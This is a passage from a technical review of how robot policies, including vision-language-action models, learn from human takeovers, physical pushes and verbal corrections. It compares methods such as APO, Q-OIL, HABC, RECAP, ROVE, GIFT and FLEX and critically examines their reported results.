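so it makes desirable actions more likely and undesirable ones less likely. If z₀ is close to zero, halving the probability of an undesirable action raises σ from 0.5 to 0.67, and halving it again raises it to 0.8. Each further reduction brings a smaller gain, so the policy has little reason to keep changing once an undesirable action has become rare.

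The weights λ_D and λ_U address a problem with VLAs that produce actions as a series of tokens, or discrete symbols. Two tokens can be equally wrong as symbols although one moves the arm a millimetre too far and the other ten centimetres. APO therefore turns the policy's tokens back into a movement and measures its distance l from the recorded one. It divides l by the total for all the examples in the batch to obtain w, then sets

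λ_D = 1 − exp(−β_D · w) and λ_U = exp(−β_U · w)

where β_D and β_U are constants. A desirable action gets more weight if the policy is still far from it, and an undesirable action gets more weight if the policy is still close to it.

The fixed window of ten actions is a rough guess at where the mistake happened. The real robot's demonstrations ran at 20 actions per second, and at that speed the window covers only half a second, compared with about two seconds for Sirius. If a person steps in late, the mistake may fall outside the window, and APO would then label it as desirable.

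### Tests under changed conditions

Xia and colleagues first tested APO with OpenVLA on four simulated tasks, using 50 attempts with interventions for each task. Average success rose from 40.5% to 48%. Training OpenVLA to copy the demonstrations and these attempts gave 39%, and the weighting scheme from Sirius gave 39.5%, although Sirius did best on one of the tasks. KTO, an existing method for learning from single labels, reached 43.5% without APO's weights, so the labels and the weights each seem to account for part of the improvement.

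They then changed the position of an object in one task, the background in another and the texture of the blocks in a third. For each change, they collected 20 attempts with interventions under the new conditions and combined them with 20 demonstrations from the original task. On a real robot, they used 20 attempts with interventions to improve a policy that placed a square piece onto a stick, and tested it 20 times in each condition. The table shows success rates:

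| Test | Before | Copying | APO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: new object position | 12% | 18% | 26% |
| Simulation: new background | 42% | 46% | 46% |
| Simulation: new texture | 10% | 4% | 12% |
| Simulation: average on the three original tasks | 39.3% | 30.7% | 45.3% |
| Real robot: usual conditions | 65% | 65% | 85% |
| Real robot: new stick position | 25% | 10% | 55% |
| Real robot: new tablecloth | 10% | 10% | 30% |
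| Real robot: new stick colour | 25% | 25% | 55% |

In simulation, APO clearly helped when the position was new, did no better than copying when the background was new, and made very little difference when the texture was new. Its results on the original tasks are more impressive. Copying made the policy forget some of its older skills, while APO improved them on average, probably in part because it limits how far the policy moves from π_ref.

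People had already corrected the policy under each simulated change, so these tests measure adaptation to a known change and don't show that corrections in one unfamiliar setting help in another. The real-robot gains are larger, but Xia and colleagues don't specify whether the 20 attempts with interventions included the altered scenes. If they didn't, the results would be much stronger evidence that the corrections carried over to new conditions. Even after training, the robot failed in 45% to 70% of trials under the altered conditions.

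Xia and colleagues also tested APO with a comparison that researchers skip for many methods. In two simulated tasks, they updated the policy after every 20 attempts and compared it with a policy that copied an equal number of full demonstrations. APO improved more, and people had to intervene less as training went on. The comparison matched the number of attempts but not the time people spent watching and steering.

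The method works with more than one model. With π0-FAST, success on two simulated tasks rose from 68% to 76% and from 64% to 74%. Xia and colleagues have tested it only on VLAs that produce actions as tokens and leave diffusion policies to future work.

Penalising the actions before a takeover should teach a policy to avoid mistakes as well as repair them, but a higher success rate could come from either. Xia and colleagues' examples mostly show repairs. The robot tries again after a failed grasp, and when a piece gets stuck, it shifts the gripper until the piece goes in. Counting first-attempt failures before and after training would show whether the penalty had also made mistakes less common.

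## Combining imperfect corrections with the system's own trials

A supervised robot also makes many attempts without human intervention. These show what the policy can do alone, and some succeed in ways nobody demonstrated. They are especially valuable if people's corrections are flawed. *Q-OIL* measured how flawed corrections are.

### How good people's corrections are

Eight people with experience steering robots each supervised a simulated arm while it learned three pick-and-place tasks. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, with a person in control for about 40,000 of them. The researchers also trained a reference policy for each task and used its value function, V*, to estimate at every step how close the robot was to success.

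People took over in response to the robot no longer making progress. Its recent progress, measured as V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}), was lower before takeovers for all eight participants. Compared with the best available action, the robot's action at the moment of a takeover was about as good as its actions at other times.

The researchers built a model of this behaviour, in which a person is more likely to step in when progress over the last nine steps falls below a threshold. On new data, the model predicted 61% of the real interventions, but only 17.5% of its predictions were correct. A rule that judged only the latest action predicted 45% of the interventions, and 11% of its predictions were correct. Recent progress therefore explains people's timing better than single mistakes do, but leaves much of it unexplained. Still, when the model replaced the human supervisors in a test of six learning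 methods, the methods ranked in the same order as they had with four real people.

To score the corrections, the researchers compared each action with the best one available:

suboptimality(s, a) = n(s, a) / n(s, a*)

Here n(s, a) is the estimated number of steps to the goal after taking action a in situation s, and a* is the reference policy's action. A perfect action scores 1. People's demonstrations averaged 1.91 and their corrections 3.16. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person took control. The person's action was better than the robot's in 69.9% of corrections for the most helpful participant, but only 51.8% for the least helpful.

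Corrections also often followed a different strategy from the one the robot finally learned. For example, a robot might learn to grasp an object from the left while its supervisor keeps steering it to the right, and both ways can work. Some corrections may therefore look worse than they were, because a reference policy that always grasps from the left could undervalue a good approach from the right. Copying corrections too strictly could also leave the robot with an unreliable mixture of the two strategies.

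### Credit leakage

Adding the robot's own attempts introduces another problem. Suppose 100 attempts reach a point where the robot has a poor grip on a cup. The policy would complete 20 of them alone. A person steps in on the other 80 and rescues 70, so 90 attempts end in success. A naive value function learns only from how attempts end, so it gives the poor grip a value of 0.9.

That figure is correct for the robot and the person together, but far too high for the robot alone. Suppose a firm grip leads to success 60% of the time, and its failures happen too suddenly for anyone to step in. The poor grip then appears better, and training reinforces it even though it relies on the person's rescues. Even if the person could rescue failures after a firm grip just as often, the values would be 0.95 for the firm grip and 0.9 for the poor one, so a real difference of 40 percentage points would shrink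 to five.

Credit leakage occurs when a human rescues a failing attempt and the resulting success counts in favour of the actions that made the rescue necessary. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) divides a rescued attempt into a normal part, a poor part and a human part, and argues that standard methods spread the credit for success over all three.

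The estimate depends on how training treats attempts with a takeover. In the cup example, the correct answer is 20%:

| Treatment of attempts with a takeover | Person steps in on all 80 | Person steps in on 40 and lets 40 fail |
|---|---|---|
| Credit them with the final outcome | 90% | 55% |
| Leave them out | 100% | 33% |
| Count them as failures | 20% | 20% |

Leaving out attempts in which the person took over gives the worst estimate if the person prevents every failure, because only successes remain. Counting takeovers as failures works here because the person steps in only when the policy would have failed. If the person also interrupted ten of the 20 attempts that would have succeeded, the estimate would fall to 10%.

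### Two critics in Q-OIL

Q-OIL treats a correction as a hint about what to explore. It adds a small bonus to the reward for every step on which a person acts, so the policy tries similar actions and keeps them only if they help with the task.

A bonus can also raise the value of the steps before a takeover, because a value function carries rewards back to earlier steps. The policy could then learn to get into trouble. RLIF relies on the same process to carry its penalty back to the actions that caused an intervention. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) warns against carrying back even penalties when a model only predicts that a person would step in, because the model's errors would distort all the earlier values.

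Q-OIL prevents the bonus from spreading by training two critics towards different targets:

Q_task(s, a) ← r + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

Q_opt(s, a) ← r + b · 1[person acted] + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

Here r is the task reward, b is the bonus, s′ is the next situation and a′ is the action the policy would choose there. The term 1[person acted] is 1 if a person was in control and 0 otherwise. The optimistic critic, Q_opt, uses the task critic's estimate of future reward, and the task critic is trained without the bonus. The policy learns to choose actions that Q_opt scores highly, and an extra term with a small weight trains it to copy the corrections.

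In most of the experiments, b was 0.025 and γ was 0.99. With a single critic, a 20-step takeover could raise the value of the situation where it began by as much as 0.025 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99¹⁹) ≈ 0.46, nearly half the reward for completing the task. With two critics, each step of the takeover gains 0.025 and the steps before it gain nothing. The bonus also matters less as people step in less often, because it applies to a shrinking share of the data.

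In simulation, the researchers varied the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5. Success stayed stable with two critics but fell with one critic as the bonus grew. In a simple grid navigation task, the bonus spread to all the squares the single-critic policy had visited, and the policy got stuck.

Even with separate critics, the policy's actions may still get credit for a person's successful rescue. In principle, the task critic should resist this because its target uses the policy's next action, a′, instead of the person's. But a neural network may give similar values to similar actions, and *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* describes inflated values in methods that use this kind of target.

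The researchers also tested Q-OIL on two-armed robots with a pretrained VLA. They kept the VLA fixed and trained a small additional policy to adjust its actions. The comparison method, BC+RL, was the same except that it had no bonus:

| Task | Method | Full task completed | Steps under human control in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket (30 trials) | BC+RL | 0% | 25.2% |
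| | Q-OIL | 50% | 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube (10 trials) | BC+RL | 30% | 23.8% |
| | Q-OIL | 70% | 10.7% |

Both methods greatly improved the first part of each task, such as picking up the bottle. The bonus improved results mainly in the harder second part. In simulation, Q-OIL's lead over other methods was largest when the corrections were poorest. With a perfect supervisor, most methods did well, and HG-DAgger, which simply copies corrections, was competitive.

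These results are good evidence that policies make better use of imperfect corrections with the bonus. They do not show how much the corrections contribute, because the policies in both rows of each comparison learned from corrections.

### Outcome labels that stop at a takeover

Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, deal with credit leakage by recording who was in control. If nobody intervened, their method, HABC, applies the outcome label to the entire attempt. Otherwise, it labels only the policy's final stretch after the last takeover.

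If an attempt lasts 600 steps and succeeds, with a person in control from step 300 to step 400, HABC labels the last 200 steps as successful. It leaves the first 300 unlabeled so that they don't get credit for the person's rescue. It trains on the person's actions as demonstrations, whether or not the attempt succeeds.

This is the "leave them out" treatment in the cup example, so it works only if operators let some attempts fail. In the experiments, operators took over in about half of the failing attempts and completed the task themselves. The other half ended in failure and supplied the negative examples. This split corresponds to the 33% in the table, which is still too high but much better than 100%.

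HABC trains two estimates from these labels. One is p, the probability that the policy will succeed from the present situation. The other is the number of steps left until success, which it learns only from successful stretches, including those in which a person was in control. Each successful step by the policy then gets a weight in training:

g = 1 + tanh((1 − p) · A_v + p · A_e)

A_v is the change in the log-odds of success during the step. A_e is the reduction in the estimated number of steps left, minus one for the step just taken. When p is low, the weight depends mainly on whether the step makes success more likely, and when p is high, on whether it saves time.

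For example, a step might raise the log-odds by 0.5 but bring the robot no closer to finishing, so A_e is −1. The step's weight is 1.20 if p is 0.2 but only 0.27 if p is 0.95, because success is then almost certain and the step wastes time. Steps from failed attempts get no weight, while demonstrations and corrections start with a weight of 1.

The policies began with 200 demonstrations per task. The robot then made 100 attempts in each round of training, with three rounds in the first phase. Each success rate below comes from 50 trials:

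| Training | Pencil pouch | Paper bag | Snack bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 36% | 44% | 12% |
| HABC, first phase | 60% | 78% | 22% |
| HABC, best version after further rounds | 92% | 88% | 38% |

In the first phase, HABC beat every other method tested with the same training budget. A policy that copied an equal mixture of demonstrations and corrections did worse than the original policy on the pencil pouch and the snack bag. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the mixture putting too much emphasis on the situations where people intervene.

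None of the comparisons isolates the effect of the rule about takeovers. The closest is with a method that lacks the rule, but that method also uses a single critic and discards most of the robot's actions instead of weighting them. The last row of the table somewhat overstates performance because it reports the best version of each policy. As with Sirius, no policy received additional demonstrations in place of corrections.

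### RECAP

The robotics company Physical Intelligence has applied a similar combination to longer tasks. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), in *π*0.6*, call their method RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". It starts with a VLA and a value function that have already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. The procedure for a new task is:

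1. The VLA trains on demonstrations of the task.
2. The robot attempts the task, sometimes with an operator who can take over, and a person labels each attempt a success or a failure.
3. The value function trains on all the data collected for the task so far.
4. The value function judges the robot's actions, and the VLA trains on all the data together with these judgements.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat.

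The value function learns from a simple reward:

r_t = 0 at the end of a successful attempt

r_t = −C_fail at the end of a failed attempt

r_t = −1 at every other step

C_fail is a large number. In a successful attempt, the total reward from any point onwards is minus the number of steps left. The value function predicts this total from the camera images and the instruction, so its estimate drops when the robot makes a mistake or gets stuck.

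RECAP then calculates the advantage of an action, which measures whether things went better afterwards than the value function had predicted:

A(o_t, a_t) = r_t + … + r_{t+N−1} + V(o_{t+N}) − V(o_t)

Here o_t is what the robot observes at time t, and N is 50 steps, or one second. If the value function estimates that 1,000 steps remain, and a second later that 900 remain, the advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, because the robot made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps. If the robot instead crumples a shirt it has just folded, and the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,400 in that second, the advantage is −450.

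An action counts as good if its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task. The VLA receives this judgement as text, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", and learns which actions go with each label, so bad attempts remain useful. When the robot is in use, the label is always positive. Policies trained on the same data with two established reinforcement learning methods completed far fewer tasks per hour.

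#### Corrections always count as good

RECAP labels every correction positive without using the value function. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that operators do not always act optimally and that taking over can disrupt the task. In the Q-OIL study, for example, nearly a third of participants' takeovers moved the robot away from the goal. According to the earlier version of the paper, *π*0.6* (2025), corrections mainly fix large mistakes and show the robot behaviour it would not have found alone. They do little for finer qualities such as speed, which the robot improves through its own attempts.

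Fang and colleagues point out that RECAP does not distinguish the steps the robot controlled from those the operator controlled. If an operator rescues an attempt, the data still treats the steps before the takeover as leading to success. The robot's mistake then receives only a penalty for lost time instead of the much larger penalty for failure. Attempts without an operator reduce this problem because their failures receive the full penalty.

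In each round, the VLA and the value function restart from their original pretrained versions and train on all the data for the task. Amin and colleagues found that this prevents the models from drifting over several rounds. A correction takes effect only after this retraining, which uses about 200 GPU-hours on average.

#### Results

Amin and colleagues measured the success rate and throughput, the number of tasks completed successfully per hour. They compared RECAP with the same model trained on demonstrations of each task. RECAP more than doubled throughput for making espresso and for folding varied laundry, and cut failures by about half. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry.

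For three tasks, they also report how much data the robots collected in each of two rounds:

| Task | Attempts per round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 alone | Throughput rose by 50%; success passed 90% after the first round |
| Folding a T-shirt with its collar facing up | 600 alone | 97% success |
| Assembling boxes | 600 alone and 360 with an operator | Throughput fell at first, then doubled; about 90% success at both folding and labelling |

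The two T-shirt experiments involved no corrections. In the second, the shirt always started in a position from which the original policy often folded it with the collar facing down. The robot's own attempts were enough to remove this mistake.

Amin and colleagues also trained a policy on only demonstrations and corrections, leaving out the robot's unassisted attempts. On the T-shirts and shorts, it did worse than a policy trained on all the data. They do not report a box assembly test that keeps the unassisted attempts but leaves out the corrections, so it is unknown how much the corrections contributed to the improvement in that task. They say only that the relative value of the two kinds of data depends on the task and that using both generally works best.

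Amin and colleagues tested the robots in the same setting where the robots had collected their data. The results show that RECAP can make a policy faster and more reliable in a particular workplace, but they don't measure how well the improvement carries over to another. A robot did fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours, which is encouraging, but the demonstration had no comparison.

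### Hesitant takeovers

Labelling every correction as positive is riskier when the robot is hard to control. In *ROVE* (2026), operators wore a headset and motion-capture equipment to control a humanoid robot with dexterous hands, and had to match the robot's pose before taking over. Even skilled operators often hesitated or pulled the hands back at first, so the method separates this adjustment from the recovery that follows.

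ROVE uses almost the same reward as RECAP, but it also gives a takeover the full penalty for a failure, which is the "count them as failures" treatment in the cup example. The penalty comes at the end of the adjustment period, so the operator's hesitation counts as part of the failure and only the later actions count as part of the recovery. The value function scores corrections the same way as the robot's actions, so they do not automatically count as good.

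It also learns optimistic estimates, because averaging over clumsy and skilful recoveries would underestimate what can be achieved from a situation. During training, it gives more weight to results above its estimate than to those below it. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, a result above the estimate would count nine times as much as one equally far below it.

Over three rounds, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster, based on 20 and 30 trials respectively. A policy trained with HG-DAgger on the same kind of data did worse than one trained only on demonstrations, and it often hesitated, as the operators had. ROVE had a higher average success rate than a version of RECAP that labelled all actions after the adjustment period as positive. The two methods also trained their value functions differently, so the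 labels may account for only part of the gap.

With a 50-step lookahead in the value function, moving the penalty to the start of the takeover reduced success on the whiteboard task from 65% to 50%. That is a difference of three trials in 20, so it supports the idea but doesn't prove it.

### Keeping only the successes

The simplest approach uses no value function. *Human-in-the-loop Online Rejection Sampling for Robotic Manipulation* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Hi-ORS, which discards every failed attempt and trains the policy to copy the successful ones, including those in which a person helped. This excludes corrections that did not lead to success and avoids the errors in estimating values that are common when a policy plans many actions at once.

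Across three tasks, Hi-ORS improved success by an average of 23.3% compared with copying demonstrations. In the hardest task, inserting a thin bottle of moisturiser into a base, the policy succeeded in eight of ten trials after 1.5 hours of training with human corrections, and in none without them. Lu and colleagues explain that without corrections, the robot would take extremely long to produce a success it could learn from.

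Hi-ORS has no protection against credit leakage, so when a person rescues an attempt, the policy also copies the robot's actions before the takeover. The trained policy could try again after a failed grasp or insertion, and it succeeded more often when allowed more tries. It may therefore have learned to repair mistakes but not to avoid them, though Lu and colleagues do not report how often the first try succeeded.

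### How much of the improvement comes from the person

How much a person's corrections contribute seems to depend mainly on how often the policy already succeeds alone. If it succeeds in 1% of attempts, 300 attempts will produce about three successes, which is very little to learn from. If it succeeds in half of them, the robot will have about 150 successes and can compare fast attempts with slow ones. The moisturiser task is close to the first case, and corrections were essential. T-shirt folding is closer to the second, and the robot improved without any corrections.

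In the HABC and ROVE experiments, policies that copied human corrections sometimes did worse than policies that had never seen any. The corrections helped when they were combined with a way of judging them or with the robot's own successes. So not everything a policy gains after interventions comes from the person's skill. On tasks the robot can already do fairly well, its own trials probably account for most of the improvement, especially in speed.

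However, the robot's trials also depend on people. In RECAP, someone has to judge each attempt and put the objects back afterwards. The T-shirt collar experiment involved no corrections, but people still decided that a collar facing down counted as a failure, and the robot learned this preference from 1,200 judgements of success or failure. An operator might have conveyed it sooner by turning one shirt over.

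Corrections should matter more in unfamiliar conditions, where a policy may hardly ever succeed on its own. But credit leakage is also worst there, because nearly all the successes are rescues. None of these experiments tested this directly by introducing a new condition and comparing training with and without corrections.

Learning from outcomes also helps little when a relevant fact is hidden. If half of all fridges open from the left and nothing in view shows which ones, a value function trained on many kitchens will give a pull at the left edge about the same middling score everywhere, however many attempts it learns from. To find the correct edge in a particular kitchen, the policy still has to use its recent history and infer why the person stepped in.

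## Working out the reason behind a correction

Suppose a robot is about to carry a cup of coffee over a laptop, and a person pushes its arm 20 cm to the left. A robot that copies the push will move 20 cm to the left next time too. If the laptop is then on the left, the copied movement takes the coffee over it. A robot that has learned to keep coffee away from laptops can find a good path in both cases, because the reason for the push still holds even though the correct movement has changed.

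The reason for a correction is a fact about the person that the robot can't observe directly, just as it can't see which way a fridge opens. Most robots don't try to infer it. Under impedance control, the usual way of handling contact with people, the arm gives way like a spring when someone pushes it and returns to its planned path when they let go.

### Learning from a push

Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2017, which Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, develop further. The robot scores each possible path ξ by adding up weighted features:

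R(ξ) = θ₁ · Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂ · Φ₂(ξ) + …

Each feature Φ measures one aspect of the path, such as the height of the cup or its distance from a laptop. The weight θ sets how much that aspect counts and whether more of it is better or worse. The robot plans the path with the highest score, so a push suggests that its weights are wrong.

After a push, the robot bends its planned path as in the scheme of Jeon and colleagues, then shifts the weights according to how the features changed:

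θ_new = θ + α · (Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

Here ξ_R is the path the robot had planned, ξ_H is the bent path, and α is the step size. The rule follows from assuming that people push the robot towards better paths but avoid unnecessary effort. The robot replans straight away, so a push near the start of a task can improve the rest of it. Someone who pushes a cup closer to one table also teaches the robot to stay close to a second table further along.

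In a simulation, a robot using this rule learned to avoid a laptop after four corrections. A robot that only bent its path needed more, because each push affected only the nearby part of the path.

Ten people then corrected a real arm that held a cup at the wrong angle, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. They used less force and spent less time pushing when the robot learned than when it used impedance control. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning robot's understanding of the task at 5.1, compared with 1.7 for impedance control, but they did not find it more predictable. The task was fairly easy for the robot, though, because its features already included the one people wanted to correct and it had only one weight to learn.

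### Unintended learning

A push often changes more than the person meant to change. Suppose the robot starts with weights of zero for the cup's height and its distance from a laptop, and the step size is 2. A person pushes the cup down, which lowers the path by 0.3 m on average, but accidentally moves it 0.1 m closer to the laptop. The new weights are

height: 0 + 2 × (−0.3) = −0.6

distance from the laptop: 0 + 2 × (−0.1) = −0.2

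The robot has correctly learned to keep the cup low, since its weight against height has risen by 0.6. It has also wrongly learned to favour being near the laptop, by a weight of 0.2.

Later, the robot must choose between two equally long paths at a height of 0.4 m. One passes 0.5 m from a laptop and scores −0.24 − 0.10 = −0.34. The other passes 0.2 m from it and scores −0.24 − 0.04 = −0.28, so the robot chooses the riskier path. The robot applies a false reason to new situations just as it would a true one, so it can make mistakes in places where nobody ever pushed it.

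To reduce this problem, Losey and colleagues assume that a person wants to change only one feature at a time. The robot scales the features to make them comparable, then updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. In the example, it learns about height and ignores the laptop, so both later paths score −0.24.

They tested this rule with a simulated person who tended to accidentally pull the cup towards their own body. The person had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated one at a time. The two methods did equally well when the simulated person pushed perfectly.

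The results with 12 real people were mixed. When both the angle and the height of the cup were wrong, updating one weight at a time produced more accurate weights. When only the height was wrong, it preserved the robot's knowledge of the angle but learned the height less accurately. It caused fewer changes in the wrong direction in both tasks, but people's corrections took no less time or force.

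The rule also fails if the accidental change is larger than the intended one. If the push had lowered the cup by 0.1 m and moved it 0.3 m closer to the laptop, the robot would have learned only the mistake. Considering several pushes together might help, since people may use a second push to undo a side effect of the first. Losey and colleagues treat each push as separate evidence, whereas *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) presents a method for learning from the whole sequence.

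### When the robot has no feature for the reason

A more serious failure occurs when the true reason is not among the robot's features. Suppose a person turns a tilted cup upright, but the robot's only feature is the cup's height. The push also changes the height slightly, so the robot adjusts the weight it gives to height. Updating one weight at a time can't prevent this, because none of the robot's weights corresponds to the true reason. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, show a robot arm that learns false weights this way and starts to oscillate.

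Their remedy is to judge how well any known feature explains the push, and to learn less when none does. The robot compares the actual push u with u*, the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

β = k / (2λ · (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of components in the push, and λ reflects how much people dislike effort. A high β means the person pushed efficiently if they were trying to change those features.

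Suppose only downward force affects the height feature. If a person pushes with 3 newtons downwards and 1 sideways, ‖u‖² is 10. The gentlest push with the same effect on height is 3 newtons straight down, so ‖u*‖² is 9 and the difference is 1. If the sideways force is 4 newtons instead, ‖u‖² is 25, the difference is 16, and β is a sixteenth as large. Most of the second push was sideways and didn't affect height, so the person probably had another aim.

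The robot converts β into a probability p that a known feature explains the push, and scales its learning accordingly:

θ_new = θ + α · p · (Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

With p = 0.1, a push that would have changed the weight for height by 0.6 changes it by 0.06. To find out which values of β indicate a missing feature, Bobu and colleagues told 12 people what to correct and recorded their pushes.

Another 12 people tried the method on four tasks. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, its paths were closer to the intended ones than with ordinary learning, and participants reported less unintended learning. When it had the feature, the two methods did about equally well. Participants did not rate the robot as better at completing the tasks, which makes sense because ignoring a push keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't teach it to hold a cup upright.

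The method can also be confidently wrong if a known feature happens to change along with the missing one. Bobu and colleagues asked people to demonstrate how to keep a cup away from their bodies. The robot had no feature for this, but it had one for distance from a laptop. Some people's paths also stayed away from the laptop, and the robot concluded from such a path, with high confidence, that the laptop was the reason. More varied corrections would help, since a false explanation is unlikely to fit all of them. The method also can't distinguish a push made for an unknown reason from a clumsy one.

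### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Letting people rearrange the scene can provide more varied evidence. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) replay the same robot motion while a person moves virtual objects until the motion becomes acceptable. Pushing a robot's arm away from a laptop also changes the arm's posture, path length and distance from the table's edge. If the person moves the laptop instead, the robot's motion stays the same, so only the laptop can explain the correction.

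In one test, a cup stood next to a laptop, and the robot had to avoid only the laptop. When trained on movements of the arm, all the models learned to avoid the area around both objects. One model learned approximately the right rule from examples in which the laptop moved. As with the rug on the slippery floor, changing the scene made it possible to tell the two explanations apart.

People can also use such edits to express preferences about how objects relate to one another, such as keeping a cup away from a laptop when the robot is holding neither. They can't express this by pushing the robot's arm. However, the successful model relied on measurements the researchers had designed by hand, and two more flexible models learned to avoid too wide an area. Ngui and colleagues also made all the edits themselves, so it isn't known how well other people would use the method.

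### Carrying a reason over to new objects

A robot that has learned to keep coffee away from laptops may still carry it over a phone. To avoid this, the robot must identify which new objects the reason for keeping coffee away from laptops also applies to. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to do this in two stages.

The model first compares people's demonstrations with the paths of a simple planner in the same scenes, and describes in words what the people seem to want. For the coffee, it might write that liquids should stay away from electronics that water can damage. When the robot later meets a new object, the model judges whether the object is relevant to this intent. If it is, the robot treats it as the matching object from training, and otherwise as a distraction. The score of a path ξ in the new scene is

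R_new(ξ) = R(f(ξ))

where f replaces the new objects with familiar ones and R is the reward function the robot has already learned. A phone therefore counts as a laptop, and the robot needs no retraining.

The intent behind a correction matters because objects can resemble each other in misleading ways. If someone has shown a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class, the robot should treat modelling clay as another art supply, but not a toothbrush. A robot that matches objects by appearance or name tends to get this wrong.

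Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, measuring how often it picked whichever of two paths a person would prefer. Its accuracy was about 20% higher than the next best method's when packing a backpack or filling a drawer, and 7% higher when carrying a mug or sweeping around a spill. The other methods included the same language model without a stated intent, so the improvement did not come only from the model's general knowledge. On a real robot arm, GIFT favoured packing the clay and storing a phone with the valuables.

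These results are good evidence that reasons generalize to new objects better than resemblances do. However, they come from demonstrations, and a single push gives the language model much less information. GIFT also needs to describe the intent at the right level of generality. If the description is too narrow, the robot ignores the phone, and if it is too broad, the robot might keep the cup away from the coffee machine. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this level varies unpredictably and that GIFT doesn't yet hold back when it is uncertain.

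GIFT can spread mistakes too, because it leaves the learned reward unchanged. If a careless push has taught the robot to favour being near laptops, treating phones as laptops will make it favour being near phones as well. The method also assumes that the person still wants the same thing.

### Words that describe a movement

People can spare the robot some of this guesswork by telling it what they want. An early example is *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which built on DAgger but replaced corrections of the robot's actions with verbal ones. *Dual-Actor Fine-Tuning of VLA Models* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines both kinds of correction in a scheme called talk-and-tweak.

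When an operator corrects the robot with a hand controller, the system writes a matching command, so the operator doesn't have to say anything during training. The system adds up the movement along each axis over five time steps and includes any direction in which the robot moved more than 1 mm, producing commands such as "move right and forward".

The policy has two parts. The primary actor performs the task by generating actions from random noise. The refinement actor learns to carry out commands by changing that noise, so an operator can later adjust the robot's movements in words. Both parts learn from the corrections, and the primary actor also learns from the robot's own attempts.

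Jin and colleagues tested the system on a robot that handled bolts. The table shows success rates over 25 trials:

| Task | HG-DAgger | Jin and colleagues' method without the refinement actor | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing a bolt upright | 28% | 88% | 100% |
| Picking up a bolt | 28% | 96% | 100% |
| Fitting a bolt into a slot | 20% | 76% | 100% |

The full method reached 100% after 101 minutes of training on the robot, while the version without the refinement actor averaged 86.7% after 128 minutes. In longer tests, the full method assembled a single bolt in nine of ten attempts and four bolts in a row in five of ten.

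Some of the improvement from 86.7% to 100% may have come from operators stepping in, since they could give commands during the tests and Jin and colleagues do not report how often they did. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the robot learned more from its corrections. The commands also leave out the reason for a correction, so "Move right" describes the push in words but not whether the bolt was off-centre or something was in the way.

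The policy also carried over poorly to new conditions. When Jin and colleagues trained it on one robot and ran it on a second, with a different background and hardware installation, success fell from 100% to 0%. Training on both robots together brought success to nearly 100% in 47 minutes, so the task was possible on the second robot. The first policy had learned movements that worked only in the first robot's setup.

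### Words that give a reason

A person's words are more useful to a robot in new conditions when they identify what matters. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a system called FLEX uses a person's words to choose which features the robot considers, then uses demonstrations to set the weights of those features. This addresses the problem of missing features, which Bobu and colleagues could only detect, because a sentence can supply the feature the robot lacks.

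If a person says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can change the features a robot considers in three ways. It can add distance from the laptop, extend this to other electronics, and remove an irrelevant feature about a wooden bowl. Pushing the robot conveys these changes poorly. A push away from one laptop doesn't show that phones matter too, and a push that leaves the bowl alone doesn't show that the bowl is irrelevant.

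The researchers compared FLEX with other methods on seven simple navigation problems, scoring paths from 0 for the worst possible to 1 for the best. FLEX scored at least 0.91 on every problem. A method that could only add features scored 1.00 when the problem required nothing else, but 0.59 when the problem required broadening an existing feature. Asking the language model for a new set of features in a single step gave erratic results, with scores from 0.64 to 0.99.

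In another test, a simulated arm received five corrections in a row, with the objects changed between corrections. FLEX learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept doing well on both earlier and later arrangements. The other methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features. Twelve people then typed their own corrections and rated FLEX better than two of these methods at understanding their intent.

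Participants in this study had to teach preferences that most people share, such as keeping a lit candle away from tissues. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges that FLEX fails on unusual ones. If someone wants their coffee right beside their laptop, within reach, the language model's common sense may conflict with that preference. FLEX also ignores information about degree, so it can't learn from "even further away" that the distance should count for more.

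People can also state a condition directly in words. Ngui and colleagues taught a robot to avoid a laptop only when it was carrying an open cup, a rule that a person could have explained in one sentence. Teaching it by example took demonstrations with an open cup and an equal number with a closed cup, to show that the rule did not apply when the cup was closed.

### Combining words with a push

A push shows roughly how far to move but leaves the reason unclear, while words often do the opposite. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combine them in a single update for each weight:

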